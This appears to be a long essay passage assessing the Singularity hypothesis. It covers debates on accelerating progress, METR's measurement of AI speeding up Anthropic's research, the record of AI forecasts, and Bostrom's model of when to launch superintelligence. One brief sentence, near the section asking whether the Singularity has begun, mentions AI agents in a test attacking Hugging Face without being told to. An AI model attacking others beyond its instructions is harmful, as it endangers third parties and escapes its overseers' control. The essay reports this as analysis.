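In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge on the speed of progress during a discussion of Vinge's claims on the Extropians' mailing list. A selection of 15 posts survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computer processors had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much change in the rate of growth.

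Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might still have been too weak to matter. If their total power kept growing, he argued, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and might later exceed it a billionfold. Hanson replied that even if computing came to dominate the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That growth would be very fast by ordinary standards, but a constant doubling time means that p is 1, and Vinge had predicted something much faster.

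In a comment for the same discussion, Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence brings a one-time jump in output and need not make growth faster afterwards. People tend to make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers much more effective, for instance, but chips had kept improving at the old rate because designing them had become harder. Max More added that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments. If a new alloy takes six months to corrode, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait six months for the result.

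Finney's answer to the historical facts is good, because twentieth-century processors did not invent anything. But it doesn't address Hanson's claim that design gets harder, which he based on cases where better tools had helped designers.

Vinge replied with a list of outcomes in order of likelihood, after warning that betting on them was "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff first. He ranked several gentler kinds of Singularity below his second outcome, in which no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic views about the speed of those changes.

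Another member, Damien Sullivan, thought the Singularity had in one sense already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so the firm that designs it is already a kind of superhuman intelligence. The comparison suggests caution about claims of runaway progress, because large firms can hire as many clever people as they can pay for, yet their ability to design firms has not grown explosively.

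### The complexity brake and S-curves

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves called the objection about rising difficulty the "complexity brake". They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They believed that human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the mind, and that this understanding would develop far too slowly to meet Kurzweil's dates, however quickly hardware improved.

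Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain itself, since the genome contains limited information and the brain repeats many of its patterns. He also argued that software was improving fast, not just hardware. A planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped it up about 1,000 times and better algorithms about 43,000 times, which multiply to a gain of 43 million times.

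Developers of language models have since got round the obstacle Allen had in mind. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of text without first working out how brains produce thought. The brake may still apply to AI research itself, where each new method has to improve on a longer list of earlier ones.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, raised a more general objection to Kurzweil's curves. He argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which begins much like an exponential, becomes steepest in the middle and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Someone who sees only the first part will mistake it for endless acceleration. Kurzweil replied with his law of accelerating returns, according to which a new technology takes over when the old one's growth flattens.

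Modis is surely right that growth eventually meets a limit, and von Foerster's curve is a good example. But it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where the ceiling is. If a technology starts at 1 and its ceiling is 1,000, by the time it reaches 10 it is growing only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. A ceiling far above human ability would therefore make almost no practical difference to people living through the change.

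### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad brought several of these objections together in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024). His target is the claim that self-improving machines would grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond people. He thinks the claim is so striking that its supporters owe strong evidence for it, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not supply enough. He then gives reasons to expect slower growth:

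- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One slow part of a process can hold up all the others.
- Chips and power supplies eventually meet physical limits.
- Huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

The last reason depends on the choice of scale. A constant gain in chess rating from each doubling of computing power looks modest, but each gain further reduces a weaker opponent's chance of winning. Whether a steady gain in "intelligence" would have modest effects depends on what people or machines can do with it.

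Thorstad's best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from economists who found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density rose roughly a millionfold over the same period, so each tenfold gain multiplied the research needed for the next doubling by only about 1.6. If machines had done the research, and could have done ten times as much of it after each tenfold gain, progress would have sped up rapidly, with p at about 1.8 in the growth equation.

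Progress can therefore run away even as ideas become harder to find. The value of p stays below 1 only if the difficulty of research rises faster than the amount of research the machines can do. The same economists found that research in the American economy as a whole had become harder much more quickly relative to the gains, which would put p well below 1 on the same assumptions. Nobody knows which of the two cases AI research resembles more. Thorstad's point about slow steps also counts against the higher figure, because chip factories take years to build however quickly someone designs the chips.

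### What researchers measured in 2026

When Thorstad wrote, AI systems contributed so little to AI research that there was almost nothing to measure. Anthropic has since created an index of how much of its research Claude leads. In September it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

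The index measures who does the work, but not how fast it gets done. If machines did 26 per cent of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, makes a similar point about programming. If writing code is half of a researcher's work and AI doesn't speed up the other half, even instant coding can at most double her output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

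Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of a model, included direct estimates of speed. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times.

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models. They also interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their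 models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the finding that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

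METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

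The headline figure may be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and work that is harder to check may have improved less than the index suggests. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But the figure will soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

The largest difficulty is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.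 A company about to sell shares might like investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed, but it would be unlikely to want them to hear that this could be dangerous.

### How much research it takes to double progress

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her reasoning has three steps:

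1. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Since training compute did not accelerate, better methods had to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, discoveries come twice as fast only with four times the labour, and three times as fast with nine times.
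3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labour needed is higher still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of 12 times in a poll, but METR considered the poll very weak, so it adds little support to an estimate built on simple assumptions. Kwa's argument also applies here. A researcher can't be ten times as productive if half her work goes at the old speed, so if the figure is right, AI must be helping with much more than code.

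Her calculation includes the constraints that Hanson and Thorstad described. In it, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, and the labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If AI's help stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow again. Progress would run away only if each improvement in the models added more to the supply of research than to the difficulty of the next improvement.

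### What the measurements imply about p

Anthropic's automation index doesn't measure progress, so it provides almost no information about p. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 times are more informative, but a higher speed is compatible with more than one value of p. A better tool might have raised the pace once, as a faster microscope would in a biology laboratory. In that case k would increase and p would stay at 1, so progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. If the pace instead rises with every improvement in the models, p is above 1.

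Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. In his view, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it. The order of the three estimates seems to support him, but METR's estimate is higher than Haiku's because it included newer models, so part of the rise comes from a change in the data.

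A rough calculation shows how much depends on the exponent p. Cotra measures capability by effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the savings from better methods. If, for illustration, effective compute grew a hundredfold while its growth rate doubled, the exponent would be 1.15. If effective compute was by then growing a hundredfold a year, the equation would reach infinity in about seventeen months. If the growth rate had risen by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the exponent would be about 1.06 and the time almost four years. With a single jump in the growth rate and p = 1, the equation would never reach infinity.

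One year of data is not enough to decide between these cases, and von Foerster's curve had far more data behind it. But the evidence now comes from AI research itself, whereas Chalmers and his critics had to argue from brains, chips and economies. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and said that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models in AI research are getting harder to measure.

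Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for such cases, which requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

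Some of the time pressure remains even if p is no higher than 1. If progress is twice as fast as before, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models that would previously have taken four years to arrive. Legislators could allow for that by starting earlier, because the pace would stay the same while they worked. If p is above 1, the pace will keep rising while they work, so an allowance based on this year's measurements will be too small.

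## How the predicted dates have fared

The argument for urgency depends on the Singularity being near. Until AI companies began to measure their own research, the main evidence for this was individuals' predictions of its date, and several of the best-known dates have now passed.

| Who | Year made | Event named | Date given | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | An ultraintelligent machine at work on science and politics | 1978 | Missed |
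| Good | 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power for a humanlike mind, first in a supercomputer, then in a $1,000 computer | 2010 and 2030 | Power arrived early, without the mind |
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computers that match a higher estimate of the brain's power | 2020s | Roughly on time |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
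| Yudkowsky | 2000 | A project creates a mind beyond the human level | 2010 | Abandoned |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Met in short tests |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

Yudkowsky had set a target, so missing it says little about his skill as a forecaster. Good's two misses are plain failures.

Moravec's predictions have been the most accurate because he was forecasting hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike mind needs ten trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast in 2003 from ordinary Apple computers, for about $5 million. In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate tenfold but still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s, because computers had begun to improve faster. Good graphics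 cards now come close to the higher figure. But the Virginia Tech machine could not hold a conversation, and nobody then knew how to program it to do so.

Whether Kurzweil's first prediction has already come true depends on how strict the test is. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average judge 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. In 2025 two researchers in San Diego reported five-minute tests in which judges mistook GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model playing a character, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early. A bet Kurzweil made in 2002 requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test.

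Vinge knew that earlier predictions had a poor record. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that "AI enthusiasts have been making claims like this for the last thirty years". A forecast of something "within thirty years" can never be proved wrong if each new forecaster restarts the count, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His abstract makes the bolder claim that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

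### A study of 95 predictions

The record of a few famous forecasters doesn't show how forecasters do in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance.

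The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Yet 34 of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One explanation is that such a date suits forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

The method loses some information. It would reduce Vinge's range to the single year 2017, which is 24 years after he wrote and inside the suspicious band. His prediction would then already count as wrong, although his range runs to 2030.

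Armstrong and Sotala also tested a 2007 proposal by Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, that experts expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, placed the arrival of AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 per cent would have fallen within that range, so the data give Kelly's proposal little support. Milder wishful thinking is still possible, because someone who expects AI twenty years before her death also expects to be saved.

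Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts. People develop good judgement when they make similar decisions often and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody has had that practice in predicting the first human-level machine. They also distinguished "grind" from insight. A manager can estimate how long a video game will take because most of the work is familiar, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Faster chips mostly required grind, which explains why Moravec predicted them successfully, but he had not shown that a mind needed nothing more.

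### The correction

The study also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error.

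Armstrong counted the predictions again, dividing them into four groups. Researchers who worked specifically on AGI placed 54 per cent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, while other AI researchers placed 27 per cent there. Among people who were neither researchers nor futurists, half the predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Those who chose to work on human-level AI expected it soonest. Across all groups combined, 36 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead.

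AI Impacts, the research project where Grace worked, edited the same collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that predictions made before and after 2000 allowed similar lengths of time for AI to arrive. Six very early predictions were an exception, all allowing less than the median of thirty years. AI Impacts (2015) put the odds of that happening by chance at 1.6 per cent, or one half to the sixth power. In the median prediction, AI becomes more likely than not by 2037.

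Even the early predictions were better than their reputation. When Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the early 1970s, their median estimate put human-level AI fifty years away, further off than in most recent surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cautions that his form apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says that people commonly exaggerate the early hype, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. About 70 per cent of the forecasts it collected came from AI's first scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole.

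People who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field and to publish a date. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this could make experts' predictions decades too early. But when AI Impacts (2015) compared public statements with surveys, the statements gave dates less than a decade earlier, an estimate it called very rough.

### The forecasts of 2026

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that models predict better than expert judgement. Among current forecasters, the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes a model and updates it every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and of people with good forecasting records, and the website Metaculus combines estimates from anyone who submits one. Their dates differ by more than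 twenty years, partly because they are predicting different events.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, does well in a school mathematics exam and learns a video game | August 2028 |
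| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | 2027, unless people deliberately slow the work |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

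The institute's forecast is the slowest of these, but it still gives the urgency argument some support. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The middle date for that agreement, if it does come before 2100, was 2050, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent. Someone who is 30 now will be 54 then. None of the five events is a Singularity, though the fourth might start one.

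The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later, then earlier. In its first scenario, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised in April 2025, an intelligence explosion took AI past the human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028. By December the group's model gave May 2031 for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers, and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki (一色), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributed the change to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

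In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and moved their forecasts to 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. A forecaster surprised like this should trust her model less as well as change her dates. One of the new estimates, February 2027, comes from the same model, using only the runs that matched METR's result. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

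METR's figure is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely on tests much tidier than real work. He used data that Google and OpenAI had published about AI inside their own companies. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after he adjusted it upwards to allow for the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes set. Estimates from test scores range from six to nine hours, and the original AI 2027 scenario's figure was more than a hundred times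 too high. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so if the length of real tasks AI can do doubled every four months, AI would be a little over two years behind the scenario. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the scenario's from June to October, and if that continues, the delay will grow.

### Has it already begun?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others say that the Singularity has already arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, replied in July 2026 with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself.

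Good set the most demanding standard, because his machine must far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of ten tasks from a bet he had made about 18 months earlier. In November, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that METR had found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The post is reproduced with Chan and Huamani's article.

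The best opposing evidence appeared after Marcus wrote. On 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, that prompted Wang's post. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised it. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody can predict, and guessed from the problem's age that a solution was probably not close.

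Good's ultraintelligent machine does not exist yet, and one proof does not make Claude better than people at everything. But Good's feedback loop requires machines to excel only at designing machines. In that area, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express. The loop has arguably started, with people still doing part of the work.

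Vinge's Singularity required greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress, and he expected the old models of the world to fail as a result. One of his four paths to such intelligence, which people often forget, was a link between person and computer so close that "users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". A mathematician working with Claude has apparently solved a problem that had been open since 1859, so he might qualify within his own field. The proof therefore gives some support to the first part of Vinge's account. But progress in general does not yet depend on such pairs, and physicists, chemists and biologists still have to wait for their experiments.

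Marcus thinks people can still see into the future, which counts against the second part. Specialists at the AI Futures Project failed to foresee the pace of AI research three months ahead, which is a small piece of evidence the other way. Vinge also expected a runaway beyond human control. Marcus answers that people can switch AI off, and that a person at OpenAI launched the test in which agents attacked Hugging Face. But nobody told the agents to attack the company, so the incident is a poor example of people being in control. Vinge also predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level work as the Singularity approached. Marcus cites reports that employers who expected AI to replace staff are hiring again.

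The claim is weakest when judged by Kurzweil's account. Marcus takes Kurzweil's version from an interview that describes the Singularity as the moment when people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces, and almost nobody has done so. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, a yearly addition of a billion times all human intelligence, is also very far from being met. His looser definition from 2005, a period of rapid and irreversible change, is harder to apply. A historian might one day say that such a period began in 2026, but people today can't yet know whether the change is irreversible.

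### What a missed date shows

The failure of every past date does not show that the current ones will fail too, because any date that passes before the predicted machine exists has to be wrong. On the morning the Wright brothers first flew, every earlier date predicted for powered flight had also failed.

The record shows that a forecaster's confidence deserves little weight without good evidence behind it. It doesn't show that the Singularity will never happen, and evidence that it was close would still be a reason to prepare. A current forecast therefore deserves more attention than the old ones if it rests on evidence that they lacked. Good had no machine that could write a program, whereas Lifland and colleagues have measurements of AI speeding up AI research, although people dispute what the measurements mean.

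In 2021 Kokotajlo published a post describing what he expected each year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with the AI 2027 scenario and so is not a neutral judge, said most of it had come true by 2025. The post predicted American limits on chip exports almost two years later than they came, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Musk has a worse record. According to Marcus, he promised AGI by 2025.

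Legg's forecast is a useful test of the idea that AI is always twenty years away. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, which was 17 years ahead and within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. He has kept that date rather than moving it to 2043, which would again be a comfortable 17 years away. Inc. Russia reports that in late November he raised the chance to 65 per cent.

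Each year that passes without the event should raise both the probability of each remaining year in the predicted range and the probability that the event comes later or never. Suppose a reader in 1993 took Vinge's range to mean a 90 per cent chance spread evenly over the 25 years from 2006 to 2030, and a 10 per cent chance of later or never. At the start of 2027 only four of those years remain, with 14.4 per cent between them. Rescaling the 14.4 and the 10 to total 100 gives a 59 per cent chance that the event comes by 2030 and a 41 per cent chance that it comes later or never. Each remaining year is then about four times as likely as it seemed in 1993.

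The same arithmetic will apply if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects people to say then that everyone who thought one possible that year is discredited. He replies that events fall later than a well-calibrated median half the time. Someone who gave an explosion in 2027 a 40 per cent chance gave a 60 per cent chance to a year without one, while a sceptic who put the chance of an explosion at 5 per cent gave such a year 95 per cent. A year without an explosion would therefore favour the sceptic by less than 1.6 to 1. The ratio would be 19 to 1 against someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 95 per cent.

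### Acting on a range

People who receive a range of dates tend to plan for the middle of it, which can be a serious mistake. Suppose a government needs three years to recruit and train inspectors for AI laboratories, and its advisers see a 10 per cent chance of dangerous systems within three years and a 50 per cent chance within ten. If it aims to have the inspectors ready in ten years, it can wait seven years before starting, but it has a 50 per cent chance of being too late. Starting now would reduce that chance to 10 per cent.

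Starting early means paying inspectors who may have little to do for up to seven extra years. At $50 million a year, that would cost up to $350 million and cut the chance of being late by 40 percentage points. Starting early is worthwhile if being late would do more than $875 million of harm. The government can reach this conclusion without believing that the dangerous systems will probably come soon.

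The same range of dates is a poor reason to leave university or stop saving for a pension. Those decisions turn out well only if the early dates are right, and the government's advisers think it as likely as not that ten years will pass first. Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, calls for outside controls on AI companies now, without claiming to know whether a singularity is near. It argues that society is unprepared for large numbers of intelligent agents, and that companies are already using them.

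## Whether a near and enormous event should come before everything else

Even if superintelligence is only a few years away, as some forecasters expect, people would still have to decide whether to speed it up or slow it down, whether to work on it now or later, and whether to do that work instead of working on malaria or war. The answers depend on whose lives count and how much difference anyone's work would make, as well as on when superintelligence arrives.

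### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The United Nations puts the world's population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion, so roughly 0.75 per cent of people die each year. Someone who counts only people now alive, and thinks superintelligence would end death, should therefore accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

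This rule rests on several assumptions:

- Superintelligence ends death for everyone as soon as it arrives.
- A catastrophe kills everyone.
- Every death counts equally, whatever the person's age.
- Nothing else about the world gets better or worse during the year.
- People not yet born count for nothing.

The first two change how large a cut in risk would justify a year's delay. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, a cut of about 0.37 percentage points would be enough. If a catastrophe killed only half of humanity, the cut would have to be 1.5 points. The third matters less than one might expect because, although most people who die in a given year are old, they would gain as many years as a child would if death ended.

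The required cut in risk is also smaller when the danger is large. If a launch a year from now would still carry a 20 per cent risk, a fifth of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay has to lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points.

Counting future people changes the answer far more. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a point. But if something else has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation, and superintelligence would have prevented it, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.1 points. That is a million times Bostrom's figure, though still much less than 0.75.

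### Bostrom's case for a short wait

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what follows from a person-affecting view, on which only existing people count. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, this view already favoured speed in his 2014 book, but the new paper adds numbers. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease who will die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

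Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk of death from the launch must be below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

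Few people face that choice, because they could also launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His formula for the best launch date can be rearranged to give the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly chance with it, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40 and m₁ at one in 1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch superintelligence once the risk has fallen to 19 per cent.

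| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delays at the bottom of the table are short because research quickly reduces the risk. At the top, most are zero because research reduces the risk so slowly that people would die waiting for it to help. At 1 per cent a year, the formula permits a launch with a 69 per cent chance of killing everyone.

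Bostrom adds that someone should wait longer if she cares less about years in the distant future, since much of the reward comes then, or if she dislikes risking the years she already has. People should wait less if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying this year should accept a risk of about 36 per cent, while a healthy 20-year-old has little reason to hurry.

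The timing of the wait matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. He guesses that this period might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it fully.

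He also models safety tests and finds that people should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. But the tests he imagines are weak, because a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

#### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's death rate is more than three times the actual one. People now alive may well have 40 years left on average, but their chance of dying this year is much lower than one in 40 because most of them are young. On his assumption, about 1.8 billion of them would die in the next ten years, but the real number will be closer to 650 million. His rate therefore makes a short wait look much more deadly than it is.

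The error changes the results a great deal. The table below assumes a 20 per cent risk today and research that removes a tenth of it each year. The last row counts future generations and assumes both that some other catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and that superintelligence would remove that danger.

| What waiting costs | Yearly loss | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
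|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths at the present world rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| The chance of another catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

A wait of nine or ten years is a better estimate than eleven, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a person who cares only about the living, and uses their actual death rate, has reason to favour a delay about as long as the ones that supporters of a slowdown want. Bostrom warns readers against fixating on particular numbers, but one of his main conclusions is that the delays are short, and here that conclusion depends on one of those numbers.

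The last row resembles Damon Binder's model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Binder weighed the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that build up during a delay. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he thought selfish people should accept even more risk.

### The replies to Bostrom

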